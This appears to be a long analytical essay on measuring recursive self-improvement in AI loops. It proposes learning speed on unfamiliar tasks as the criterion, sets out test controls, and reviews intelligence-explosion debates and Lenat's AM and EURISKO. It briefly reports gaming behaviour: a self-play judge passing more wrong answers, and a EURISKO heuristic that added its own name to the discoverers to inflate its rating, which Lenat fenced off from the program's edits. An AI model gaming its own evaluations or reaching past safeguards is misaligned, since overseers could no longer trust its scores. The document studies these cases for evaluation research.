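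To cover a loop, the formula needs the extension to lifelong learning that Chollet mentions but does not work out. A simple version would number the tasks and write ISₖ for the system as it begins task k, including everything it has kept from earlier tasks and every change the loop has made. Replacing IS₀ with ISₖ in the definitions of P, E and GD gives a score for each task:

score of task k = GDₖ / (Pₖ + Eₖ)

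Learning faster then means that Eₖ falls as k increases, while Pₖ and GDₖ stay about the same.

This still requires a way to tell which tasks are new to the loop. Chollet also defines the generalization difficulty from one task to another:

GD from task 1 to task 2 = H(Sol₂ | Sol₁) / H(Sol₂)

He adds that the definition can cover whole sets of tasks, such as a practice set and a test set. Suppose the shortest solution to a test task is 1,000 bits long. If someone with the solutions to all the loop's practice tasks would still need 950 bits to write it, the difficulty is 0.95 and the task is almost entirely new. If they would need only 100 bits, the task is mostly a repeat. In practice, designers can check this roughly using the lengths of actual programs, as ARC Prize did for its games.

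### The test step by step

A test of the criterion could work like this:

1. Save a complete copy of every generation, including its weights, code, tools and notes.
2. After the last change to the system, write new test tasks in several families, including some on which the loop has never trained.
3. Fix the skill that counts as success and the computing budget for each task, and count the attempts each generation needs.
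4. Test every generation with its accumulated memory, and again with that memory wiped.
5. Run the loop again from the same starting system with the improver frozen, and test the resulting generations.
6. Log every change that people make to the system while the loop runs.

All generations get the same tasks, so any difference in the number of attempts that is too large for chance must come from differences between the saved copies. The log records which of those differences were made by the loop and which by people.

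### Why the tasks come last

If researchers test generation 1 on the tasks before generation 3 is built, the results could influence how the loop or its developers build it. This can happen even if nobody trains on the tasks, because choosing the version with the best score is enough.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate how much such selection can raise a score when none of the changes help. Suppose a loop tries 99 changes that have no effect and keeps each one that beats the best score so far on a fixed set of tasks. Because the scores are noisy, the loop will keep about four changes on average, and the final score will be higher than the first by about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the noise. If that standard deviation is 4 points, the score rises by about 10 points, but the expected gain on fresh tasks is zero. The calculation assumes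 that the errors are independent. If they were perfectly correlated, the loop would keep no changes.

Chen and colleagues also examined 90 studies whose authors describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Sixty per cent reported results on tasks that were not used for selection. An AI assistant did most of the classification, and in a random sample that people checked, the figure was 45 per cent.

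The grader should be as independent of the loop as the tasks are. In one self-play experiment that Chen and colleagues cite, the share of a model's answers that its own judge passed rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share that exactly matched a hidden key stayed at 20 per cent. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers, so using a different company's model as the judge may not be enough. A program that checks the answer is safer where one exists.

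Researchers usually switch off self-improvement during testing. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which a system learns on training tasks and then solves held-out ones without further updates. A test of learning speed has to allow updates, since it measures what happens while the system learns. Each generation should be free to learn within a task and then return to its saved state before the next one, so that earlier test tasks don't become practice for later ones.

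### Counting attempts

The budget has to include the computing a system does between attempts. Otherwise, a generation may need fewer attempts than its predecessor only because it uses more computing. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) likewise recommends tracking a system's performance over successive rounds within a cumulative budget. Researchers should say which resource they held equal because, as Chen and colleagues note, two systems that make the same number of proposals can still use different amounts of computing and time.

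Some runs will never reach the threshold, and dropping them can reverse the result. Suppose a test has five easy tasks and five hard ones. Generation 1 solves each easy task in 40 attempts and never solves the hard ones. Generation 3 solves each easy task in 20 attempts and each hard one in 100. If we count only solved tasks, the average rises from 40 attempts to 60, although generation 3 did better on every task. If the limit is 200 attempts and an unsolved task counts as 200, the average falls from 120 to 60.

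### Memory kept and memory wiped

*Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an evaluation of AI research agents, runs agents with and without their earlier experience, both on the same task and on a different, held-out one. The difference in score is the gain from experience. Running the same comparison on each generation of a loop shows how much of that generation's speed depends on the notes, tools and past solutions it has saved.

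A gain that disappears when researchers wipe the system's memory may still be real. The notes in memory could contain solutions to old tasks, or they could contain a good general method, such as "change one thing at a time", and wiping the memory removes both. Researchers can distinguish them by comparing the gain on familiar and new families of tasks, because stored solutions only help with similar tasks, while a general method should also help with new ones. If the gain survives the wipe, it must come from the weights or the code.

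Wiping a system's knowledge is straightforward when the knowledge is kept in files, but much harder when the loop retrains the model, because the new knowledge is then in the weights. Luo and colleagues run into this problem with a control they propose for robots. An improver revises itself twice, once with its recently acquired knowledge and once without it, and the knowledge helps only if the revision made with it is better. This works if researchers can restore an earlier copy of the memory. Restoring earlier weights would also change the improver itself, so Luo and colleagues say that systems that retrain the model need a different control.

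### Freezing the improver

In the *frozen-improver control*, the system keeps collecting results, but its improver can't change. The original improver produces generation 2 in both the control run and the normal run, so the runs can't differ until generation 3. This control therefore needs at least three generations.

If generations in the frozen run become faster learners at the same rate, a fixed improver is enough. The loop can still meet the criterion because its changes made the learner faster, but there is no evidence that it got better at making such changes. If the frozen run falls behind, letting the improver change helped.

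*Hyperagents* (2026) describes a program in which a "meta agent" writes new versions of itself and of the agent that does the tasks. As a control, the researchers kept the initial meta agent fixed, and the program made little or no progress at grading Olympiad-level mathematics.

This still doesn't show that a later improver is better than an earlier one, because the two work on different systems. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with two systems, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver can raise A by 0.1 and B by 0.8. If the old improver works on A and the new one on B, the new one looks better by 0.7, although the two are equally good. More runs of the same kind wouldn't reveal this, because the old improver would never work on B.

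A *swap test* checks whether a loop has produced a better improver by starting the old and new improvers from identical copies of the same system, with the same budget. MetaRSI, one of the loops that Chen and colleagues examined, did this with two copies of a released system. The original improver raised the score by 4.9 points and the updated one by 7.2. Of 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 reported some related comparison, but only four ran a swap test with equal budgets.

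A second experiment in *Hyperagents* was close to a swap test. With the meta agent again fixed, the program improved substantially when it started from a version that had already been through the loop in other fields. But the researchers had moved the task agent along with the meta agent, so Chen and colleagues don't count this as a swap test. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out two other ways such a test can go wrong. A new improver may work only with the learner it developed alongside, or it may do better because it has collected more useful data. Giving both improvers the same data rules out the second explanation.

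A swap test measures gains in whatever the researchers score, which is usually skill. To measure learning speed, they would have to compare how many attempts the two resulting systems need to learn unfamiliar tasks.

### Human edits and repeated runs

Engineers often repair a loop while it runs. In one robotics project Chen and colleagues describe, people made about two repairs to the software around the model for every skill change the loop accepted. Without a log of who made each change, a reader would credit the loop with all of them. The robot never succeeded at its target task in 123 rounds, although the accepted changes had all passed their tests.

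*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) describes two projects that separate the robot's own improvement from human contributions. One distinguishes updates that the robot makes through practice from human set-up and hardware changes, then tests the frozen system without human help. The other disables human correction during evaluation. If researchers keep a log of human edits, they can also apply only those edits to generation 1 and count how many attempts the edited system needs. If it needs as few as generation 3, the human edits alone can explain the speed-up.

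Finally, the whole loop should run more than once, since one good result may be luck. Only 22 per cent of the 90 studies tested the results of two or more complete runs. AIDE² compared two improvers, a human-designed agent and one that its own search had discovered, over three runs each. The final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, and AIDE² called the result inconclusive.

### Three invented loops

Suppose researchers test three loops in this way, each with three generations. They count the attempts that each generation needs to reach a fixed threshold:

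| Loop | Tasks | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All families | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | All families | 100 | 60 | 36 |
| 3 | The family it trained on | 100 | 60 | 36 |
| 3 | A new family | 100 | 98 | 97 |

Loop 1's score on a public benchmark rises from 60 to 75 to 88 per cent over the same period. It has gained skill, but its third generation learns something new no faster than its first. If a laboratory published only the benchmark scores, Loop 1 would seem to have the same kind of success as Loop 2.

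Loop 2 meets the first part of the criterion, because each generation needs 40 per cent fewer attempts than the last on every family. If engineers replaced the underlying model between generations, that may have caused the improvement. If the log records no changes by engineers, the loop made the changes and meets the whole criterion.

The frozen-improver control then tests whether the progress depended on changes to the improver. If the frozen run also gives 100, 60 and 36, a fixed improver was enough to produce all the progress. If it gives 100, 60 and 57, most of the gain from generation 2 to generation 3 depended on those changes. Researchers could follow up with a swap test, giving the old and new improvers identical copies of generation 2.

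Loop 3 matches Loop 2 on the tasks it trained on, but on the new family it saves only 3 per cent after two generations. Most of what Loop 3 gained is knowledge about one kind of task, which in Chollet's terms is a rise in P. Averaging the two families would hide this, because the averages (100, 79 and 66.5) look like healthy progress. The results for each family should therefore appear separately.

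The fall from 100 to 97 might be a small real improvement or just chance. Suppose the number of attempts varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 30. If the results for the two generations are independent, it takes about 800 tasks for a difference of 3 attempts to reach two standard errors, but only five tasks for a fall from 100 to 60. Testing both generations on the same tasks reduces these numbers, since some of the variation comes from the tasks, but a small set of tasks still cannot establish a small improvement in learning speed.

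If Loop 2 kept cutting attempts by 40 per cent each generation, generation 10 would need about one attempt per task, and the test could no longer measure progress. The researchers would then need harder tasks, which they could also give to the saved copies of earlier generations to keep the comparison fair.

### Measuring how fast agents learn games

*Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest among existing work to measuring n. In its experiments, a model with fixed weights plays games in rounds. After each round, the model studies its training games and revises its saved tools, strategies and notes for the next round. Every game starts in a fresh context, so only this saved material carries over. In the harder of two chess settings, each round has 16 training games, 12 held-out games at the same difficulty and 12 held-out games against stronger opponents. The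 model never learns the results of the held-out games.

Their measure, *plasticity*, is the gain in the held-out score for each $1,000 spent on learning. They calculate it up to the point where the learning curve has made 90 per cent of its total rise, because a model that keeps spending after it has stopped improving would otherwise look less efficient. Averaged over chess, Go and the board game Hex, the results were:

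| Model | Points gained per $1,000 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 298 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 233 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 |

Claude Fable 5 reached the highest final level, so it would rank first on a test of skill but third on a test of learning efficiency. GPT-5.6 Sol learned about five times as efficiently as Fable 5. In the harder chess setting, Fable 5 rose from 37.5 to 73.3 per cent, while GPT-5.6 Sol started near zero and reached 36.9 per cent.

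The ranking depends on the game. In NetHack, a long dungeon game, GPT-5.6 Sol's mean score fell from about 570 to about 420, and only Claude Opus 5.5 clearly improved, from about 2,000 to about 6,000. A loop could therefore seem to speed up learning on one game but not on another, which is a good reason to test it on several families of tasks.

Plasticity is a measure of learning speed, but Singh and colleagues did not test whether that speed rises. The same model revises the notes in every round, and a better chess score after 20 rounds means more skill at chess. Their games against stronger opponents show whether the skill carries over to harder chess, a much smaller step than a new kind of task. An extension could give the saved material from rounds 0, 10 and 20 of chess to separate fresh copies of the model and have each copy learn an unfamiliar game. If the copy with 20 rounds of chess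 notes needed the fewest games to reach a given score, the notes would have made the model a faster learner. The new game would have to be invented, because the models have probably read a great deal about chess, Go and NetHack.

The extension should count games as well as dollars, since a provider that halved its prices would double its model's measured plasticity without changing how the model learns. An agent may also ignore useful notes it has saved. Singh and colleagues found that models with low plasticity often had a relevant tool or note and did not use it. Such a model would do about equally well with its memory kept or wiped, even if the notes were good, so researchers should check whether a system uses its memory before concluding that the memory is worthless.

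## Whether faster learning is the right criterion

Testing every generation on newly written tasks is slow and expensive. It is worth doing only if learning speed is the right thing to look for in a self-improving loop. The argument that it is has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers can buy skill with knowledge and data, so rising skill does not show that the improver has got better.
2. Each further improvement poses problems that the loop has not met before.
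3. Solving such problems with limited experience requires learning efficiency.
4. So a loop is truly self-improving only if its generations learn unfamiliar tasks faster.

### Where the argument comes from

Only the first premise comes directly from *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which makes no claim about self-improving loops. The conclusion is an inference from Chollet's definition.

Chollet had written about self-improvement two years earlier, in a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion. In its opening, which appears in the Lifeboat Foundation's *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, he quotes Good's 1965 argument. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* reproduces Chollet's summary, which holds that general intelligence does not exist, that people's environment limits them more than their brains do, and that most human intelligence is in civilization,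 not in brains.

The essay also argues from history that a single brain cannot design an intelligence greater than its own. In a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2018), Chollet observes that billions of people have lived and none has done so. This is weak evidence about machines, since by the same reasoning someone in 1900 could have concluded that nobody could build an aeroplane. The argument also concerns one brain in one lifetime, while a large self-improvement loop has thousands of copies of a model, a staff of engineers and everything that earlier generations left behind.

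None of these passages makes learning speed the test of self-improvement, and one gives a reason not to. If most human intelligence is in civilization, a self-improvement loop could make large gains by adding to the tools and knowledge around the learner, even if the learner stayed the same.

The second premise resembles Sunehag's requirement that a successor make a *comparable further* improvement, because repeating an old advance doesn't count. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, defends the third. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from June 2026, he argues that most fields supply so little data that nobody can become proficient without *sample efficiency*, the ability to learn a lot from each example. Five months later he became a prominent critic of the conclusion.

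### Whether skill at AI research is enough

There is good evidence that developers make models more skilled by training them on large amounts of data. Patel estimates in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole* that a person has heard and read about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions, a gap he calls nearly a millionfold. He also notes that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A competitor can collect training data by querying a public model but can't see its design, so he infers that data explains most of the progress.

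He later tested this with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, by comparing public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Patel (2026) reports in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that data explained more of the improvement in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

But skill at AI research may be a special case, because a system with more of it can build a better successor. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. His definition covers only performance, so his argument doesn't depend on how many examples the machine needed to learn to design.

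Patel's version doesn't require a machine that is better at everything. He calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that can solve famous mathematical problems but "can't be my video editor". He thinks a similarly narrow system that is excellent at AI research could still produce successors that are better at everything, because a good training method tends to work in many fields.

One reply is that general intelligence doesn't guarantee design ability. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, Thorstad criticizes the philosopher David Chalmers, who defends the idea of an intelligence explosion, for conflating the two. A model could overtake its makers in law, medicine and chess without being better than them at designing models. Good avoids this problem by including design in his definition, but in a real self-improvement loop, design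 ability has to be demonstrated, and a rising score on a broad benchmark doesn't demonstrate it.

A second reply is that design skill has to work for more than one generation. The method that turned generation 1 into generation 2 will probably not turn generation 2 into generation 3, because generation 2 already has its benefits. Skill at one generation's design problem is therefore enough only if the next generation's problem is similar, which brings in the second premise.

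### Whether AI research is like mathematics

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that the next design problem may well be similar enough. His evidence is how quickly AI has advanced in mathematics. He writes that in 2023 a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and that in the autumn of 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous open questions, in 88 hours. He attributes such results to the models' great persistence and ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields, in a subject where a program can check the answers.

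Patel thinks AI research suits these strengths even better. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a long list of settled conjectures is worth less to them than one new concept. AI companies mostly want to know whether a recipe trains better models, and they will use one that nobody understands.

His example is the transformer, which researchers published in 2017. Many researchers had already identified its main component, attention, as a way to carry information across long texts. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes that somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If he is right, a system that kept trying combinations of known ideas might have found it too.

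Toby Ord, a philosopher whom Patel quotes, replies that there is very little evidence that AI systems "can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry". Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. This is a fair answer for mathematics. It casts doubt on the third premise, that unfamiliar problems require efficient learning, because a system that can check answers quickly and reliably can try a million approaches to a new problem and keep the one that works. It doesn't refute the second premise, because the open problems were unfamiliar in the strict sense that no training data contained their solutions.

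Cindy Wu and Patel disagree about whether AI research has such a check. Wu objects that improving a metric requires a good metric in the first place, and she considers most of the work of building AGI to be turning vague goals into measures that a system can't game. Patel replies that several hard measures already exist, such as a model's error in predicting text it has not seen. Another is how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen, which amounts to learning efficiency. So Patel accepts faster learning as a good sign of general progress, although he doesn't think a self-improvement loop needs it to start.

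The amount of computing a check requires also matters. A computer can verify a formal proof with very little, but a laboratory may need weeks on a large share of its chips to find out whether a new training recipe works at full scale. A recipe that works in a small experiment sometimes fails in a large one. Patel's comparison is strongest for ideas that a laboratory can test at small scale.

Research also includes problems that nobody has yet defined. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cites an experiment in which AI agents did the engineering for open-ended research questions but kept going when an approach had clearly failed. Recognizing failure early, from a few bad results, is a form of learning from limited experience.

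### Whether computing can replace efficient learning

An AI system doesn't have to learn efficiently if it can get experience cheaply. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives the example of AlphaZero, which mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. Companies now build simulated environments where models can similarly practise office work or programming. Patel adds that a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. A model can therefore be profitable even if it has to read all the public code on the internet to become a competent programmer, although nobody would employ a person who needed that much training.

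Patel himself gave the best reply. He observed that models had improved much more slowly at operating ordinary websites than at writing code, even though both are easy to check. His explanation is that practice has to be repeatable as well as checkable. A thousand agents can work on identical copies of a program, but Amazon would block them if they all practiced on its checkout page. Building a business or winning an election is even harder to practice, because the result comes after months or years and nobody can go back and change one decision. Becoming good in such fields requires learning a lot from little experience.

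AI research falls between chess and elections. Agents can repeat programming tasks and small training runs as often as the budget allows, but can do only a few full-scale runs. More computing can therefore replace efficient learning in the work that a laboratory can scale down, and the third premise holds for the rest. Nobody has a good estimate of how large each part is.

Believers in a fast takeoff can also answer that the loop will produce efficient learning along the way. In the scenario that Transformer describes, AI first automates its own research, which is mostly code. It then creates training environments for its successors and develops an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a human, which lets it master other fields with little real-world data. A test of learning speed in the loop's first months would therefore give a negative result even though the loop later succeeded. Transformer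 is sceptical that developing such an algorithm would be easy and thinks it will probably take new paradigms.

### Learning well enough and learning faster

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. The premises imply that a loop needs enough learning efficiency to solve its next problem, not that its efficiency must rise.

Suppose a laboratory can run 1,000 experiments per generation, and the next improvement takes 500. If every later improvement also takes 500, the loop can continue indefinitely even if the system never learns faster. But if each improvement takes 30 per cent more experiments than the one before, the first four take 500, 650, 845 and 1,099, and the loop stalls at the fourth. It could continue if the laboratory ran 30 per cent more experiments in each generation, or if each generation learned fast enough to need about 23 per cent fewer experiments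 than the last for the same problem.

The argument therefore also has to assume that improvements get harder and that the supply of experience can't grow fast enough to compensate. The first assumption is plausible. The second is true of full-scale training runs, at least for a company with limited money, but much less true of small experiments. With both assumptions, the argument shows only that a loop can't *keep* improving its system unless its generations learn faster, though it can improve the system several times without that.

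### Five hard cases

The criterion could exclude some self-improving loops, if faster learning is not necessary for self-improvement, or include some systems that are not self-improving, if it is not sufficient.

| Case | Learning speed on unfamiliar tasks | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| A loop that only stores solutions | Unchanged | Rising skill is not sufficient |
| A loop that finds a better training method | Rises once | Faster learning is sufficient for one real improvement, but not for a continuing series |
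| A loop that only buys more computing | Rises, up to a limit | Faster learning is not sufficient unless computing is held equal |
| A fast learner that never changes itself | High and constant | A high speed is not sufficient |
| Human science | Constant for individuals, probably rising for institutions | Faster learning by each member is not necessary |

The loop that only stores solutions, like the third of the invented loops, is the easiest case. Most people would call it a growing archive and agree with the criterion that it isn't self-improving. The case is harder if the archive contains tools. A program that makes every experiment ten times cheaper is also a stored result, and it speeds up all later research even though the model using it learns no better from each experiment.

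Suppose next that a loop discovers a training method that lets a model learn any subject from half as much data. The loop passes because it has made learning faster. A tester could still miss the improvement, because the finished model may be no quicker at picking up a rule from a few examples in conversation. Learning in training and learning in conversation differ greatly in today's models. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *What I've been thinking about this weekend*, Patel describes models as very sample-efficient with information in front of them, and he leaves open whether they have become any more efficient in training. A complete test would measure both.

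Better filtering of training data is a borderline version of this case. Patel and Han found that it was one of the main sources of progress in pre-training data, along with better ways of generating synthetic text. With a good filter, a model reaches the same skill after reading less text, but somebody still has to collect the unfiltered text. Whether the filter makes learning faster depends on whether the tester counts the text the model reads or all the text collected.

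Now take a loop whose only change is to spend its earnings on more chips and train a bigger copy of the same model. One might expect its learning speed to stay the same, but bigger models learn more from each example. The 2022 Chinchilla paper, from DeepMind, fitted a formula for a model's prediction error:

error = c + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B and c are constants. When developers divide their computing optimally between a bigger model and more data, the two fractions are about equal. An infinitely large model would have no first fraction, so the second could nearly double before the error returned to its old level. Because the error falls slowly as data grows, the infinite model could reach that level with roughly 90 per cent less data. Patel uses this calculation to argue that size alone can't close a gap of a thousandfold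 or more between models and people.

A loop that only buys more chips can pass the test for a while, even if its improver has no insight. Its learning speed would eventually stop improving, because the total gain available is about tenfold. Training every generation with the same amount of computing would rule out this case sooner.

A fast learner that never changes itself would do very well on ARC-AGI-3 and equally well next year. It is intelligent in Chollet's sense but is not improving itself, which is why the criterion is based on the trend in learning efficiency. Such a system could still be extremely useful in an AI research loop. If it learned as well as a good human researcher, a company could run many thousands of copies around the clock. As long as new experiments kept pace with the difficulty of the problems, the copies would keep producing better products, and perhaps better models,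 without any change in themselves. The criterion would correctly classify the copies as not improving themselves, but it could mislead someone who used it to predict the speed of AI progress.

Human science is the hardest case for this criterion because it is the best example we have of sustained improvement, yet there is no clear evidence that physicists today learn faster from the same lessons than physicists did in Newton's time. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity in Hyperdimensional, similarly argues that each generation of people leaves the next more knowledge and capability to build on, but parents do not design better brains for their children.

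One could reply that the learner in this case is the whole institution. Whether it learns faster then depends on what counts as the "self" in recursive self-improvement, a question Salvaggio raises. A university, with its libraries, instruments and statistical methods, may well learn faster than it did in 1700. Faced with an unfamiliar disease, it would probably need fewer patients to find out whether a treatment works, because randomized trials make better use of each patient. That would be a gain in learning efficiency outside anybody's brain, as Chollet's essay suggests. It could also be a gain in priors, since the modern university knows far more biology. Nobody can give the university of 1700 the same disease to study, but researchers can do the equivalent with saved copies of a loop.

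A loop that improved the way science does would look stagnant to somebody who tested it only with its memory wiped.

### Rival criteria

A simpler criterion is *research output*, such as code written, experiments completed or papers produced. It is easy to count, but a loop can raise it just by running more agents. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects AI systems to become superhuman at the engineering that large training runs require. He thinks this will make experiments much easier but will not make the models "dramatically different in nature". If he is right, output could multiply while learning efficiency barely changes.

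*Speed of progress* measures skill gained per month, and recent estimates of AI-driven acceleration at laboratories use this sort of figure. Researchers who worry about risk have a good reason to prefer it. The research organisation Forethought notes that faster AI development may outrun safety research and careful decision-making. That danger does not depend on whether the models have become better learners. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also applies the term recursive self-improvement to cases in which AI only multiplies the speed of progress and to cases in which the gains soon fizzle out.

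The test for *compounding* is whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's newsletter, describes the debate as a race between ideas getting harder to find and AI getting better at finding them. Suppose it takes 12 months to double some measure of AI capability, and each doubling also doubles the speed of research. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 12 × 1.5 / 2, or 9 months, and the third takes 6.75 months. In theory, an unlimited number of these shrinking intervals fits into four years. If each doubling takes three times as much work as the last, the intervals are 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down even though AI does more and more of the research.

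Two analyses apply this criterion and differ on the likely result. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automates AI research. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger than it is now just to sustain itself, though he says he could be wrong.

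Ball distinguishes weak from strong recursion by who is in control. In *weak recursion*, a technology is important in making more and better versions of itself. Iron Age smiths used iron tools to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for new railways. Ball considers this the normal pattern in the history of technology and one of its most powerful forces. In *strong recursion*, a technology plans and builds its successor on its own. As far as anyone knows, that has never happened, and Ball sees almost no evidence of it in AI laboratories, where people still seem to decide what the systems should work on.

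The distinction between weak and strong recursion is independent of learning speed. If engineers use AI agents to find a training method that halves the data a model needs, the new model learns faster, but the recursion is weak. The recursion is strong when a system builds its successor without any help, even if the successor is only bigger and its learning speed rises no more than the added size allows. Strong recursion is clearly the better criterion for questions about human control, but it doesn't show whether the successor is a better learner.

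Learning speed affects compounding, but perhaps less than one would think. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that inefficient learning delays every step by about the same proportion. If every step in the first example takes 50 per cent longer, the intervals become 18, 13.5 and about 10 months. Progress starts later but still accelerates, even though learning efficiency doesn't improve.

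The weak point is the assumption that the delay stays the same. Early improvements may come from code and small experiments, where practice takes few resources, while later ones may depend more on full-scale runs or results from the outside world. Suppose the delay starts at zero and each step multiplies the time needed by a further 1.5. The intervals are then 12, 13.5 and about 15 months, so the loop slows down instead of accelerating. Under those conditions, a loop whose generations learned faster could keep accelerating while one that only had more agents could not, so measuring learning speed would help predict which loops will stall.

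## Programs that modify themselves, judged by learning speed

AM and EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s and early 1980s, are the best-known self-improving programs to have stalled, and Lenat spent years working out why. Several later programs have also changed their own rules, code or training. Three questions help show how close each program came to learning faster: whether anyone measured how quickly successive versions learned unfamiliar tasks, whether anyone ran a frozen-improver control, and whether the gains carried over to other kinds of task.

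### AM and the help it got from Lisp

AM, a program from 1976, explored elementary mathematics with no particular problem to solve. It started with about 100 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "if a concept has proved useful, try to generalize it". It kept a ranked list of small tasks, each with reasons for doing it, and worked on the top one. Lenat's *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* reports that AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts in an hour, including the natural numbers and arithmetic.

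Each concept in AM contained a short Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of it. The program for "set of sets" checked that something was a set whose elements were all sets. AM made new concepts by editing these programs. If it replaced "set" with "list", it had a test for lists of lists, and it could then look for examples and patterns.

Ken Haase partly rebuilt AM and EURISKO at MIT. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987), an internal working paper, describes how AM found the prime numbers. AM found that some factorizations were pairs and others were not, so it made the pairs a separate concept and examined which numbers had only those. It then restricted addition to primes, found that the sums were the even numbers, and arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, a famous open problem.

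AM could change its concepts but not its heuristics. As it worked, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and its edits produced fewer and fewer useful concepts. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, traces AM's early success and later failure to Lisp. The language has deep roots in mathematics, so many useful mathematical ideas are very short Lisp programs, and a small change to one often gives another. He writes that this makes AM's success look much more like a fluke. He and John Seely Brown made the same argument in 1984, in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work*.

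In Chollet's terms, the choice of language was a prior. Suppose a program builds definitions by picking each piece at random from ten building blocks. If a useful concept takes three pieces in one language and six in another, a random attempt finds it about once in 1,000 tries in the first language and once in a million in the second. The first language supplies about 10 bits of the solution before the search starts, although nobody wrote the concept into the program. An observer who counted only attempts would credit the program with learning quickly.

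This also explains why AM slowed down. The prior covered concepts a few lines long, and after AM had found those, it needed more attempts for each new one. A self-improving loop should instead learn faster as its knowledge grows.

Haase found a related problem in the heuristic behind AM's most celebrated step, from sets to numbers. The heuristic took two lists of the same length and replaced every element with the same symbol, which made the lists equal. Lenat looked at these strings of identical symbols and named them "Numbers". But the heuristic recognized only simple changes to lists, such as adding or reordering elements. Its output had no structure that it could work on, and AM used it only once. Haase concludes that a discovery program can keep going only if it can build new concepts from the ones it has already produced.

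Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a success because it behaved in interesting and novel ways, but a methodological failure because nobody ran follow-up studies to find out what caused its successes and failures.

### EURISKO

Lenat's remedy was to let the program discover heuristics as well. He originally planned to treat heuristics as one more field to explore and let the old ones work on one another. The results were repeatedly terrible. Each heuristic had an "if" part and a "then" part, both large blocks of Lisp, so almost any edit broke it.

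Over six years, Lenat and his program split these blocks into dozens of smaller labelled fields, or *slots*. For example, many heuristics ended by printing something, so printing got its own slot. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three, and edits began to produce valid heuristics again. EURISKO also defined new slots itself, about one for every seven heuristics it found. New slots come closest to improving the program's ability to improve itself, because they make later edits more likely to work. But Lenat created many of them, so the program was only partly responsible for this improvement.

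In one episode, EURISKO learned from a bad edit to one of its own heuristics. The heuristic had often been useful, so EURISKO tried to generalize it by changing an "and" in its condition to an "or". The condition was then met much more often, but the new version was never relevant. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several new heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, including one against replacing "and" with "or" in such conditions.

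Other edits went wrong in ways Lenat had not expected. One new heuristic quickly earned almost the highest possible rating. He found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Because heuristics could edit any safeguard he might add, he moved a small core of code out of their reach. EURISKO could in principle edit its own control code as well, but every attempt caused bugs.

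EURISKO's most famous result came from Traveller, a war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. The rules ran to more than 100 pages, and a ship had about 50 adjustable features. Lenat entered by hand 146 concepts describing the game and a sensible fleet of 20 large ships. EURISKO changed the fleet, simulated battles between versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. Its changes were random at first, and later these rules guided them.

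The result was a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody involved had ever played the game. The designs exploited loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on a crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO gave ships that needed 99 people a crew of 101, and the first hit removed only one person. Lenat did not regard the designs as insights into naval warfare.

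Lenat checked EURISKO about every 12 hours of running time, removed heuristics he considered invalid and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit and the program 40 per cent.

For 1982 the organizers changed the rules, which made much of the old fleet illegal or useless. EURISKO won again, this time with mostly fast, unarmoured ships. Lenat reports that most of the general heuristics the program had learned about the game still held. One of them recommended nearly extreme designs, and the program used it to quickly find a ship that played a key role.

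This was almost a test of learning speed. The new rules made the task partly unfamiliar, and the winning design was so different that EURISKO cannot simply have reused the old one. But there was no comparison with a copy that lacked the 1981 heuristics. If such a copy had needed 500 hours to design a winning fleet and the experienced one 100, the heuristics would have made the program a faster learner, at least for this game. Lenat reports only the total computing time for the whole project, 1,300 hours. He had also learned a great deal about Traveller in the meantime, and he was still choosing which heuristics to keep.

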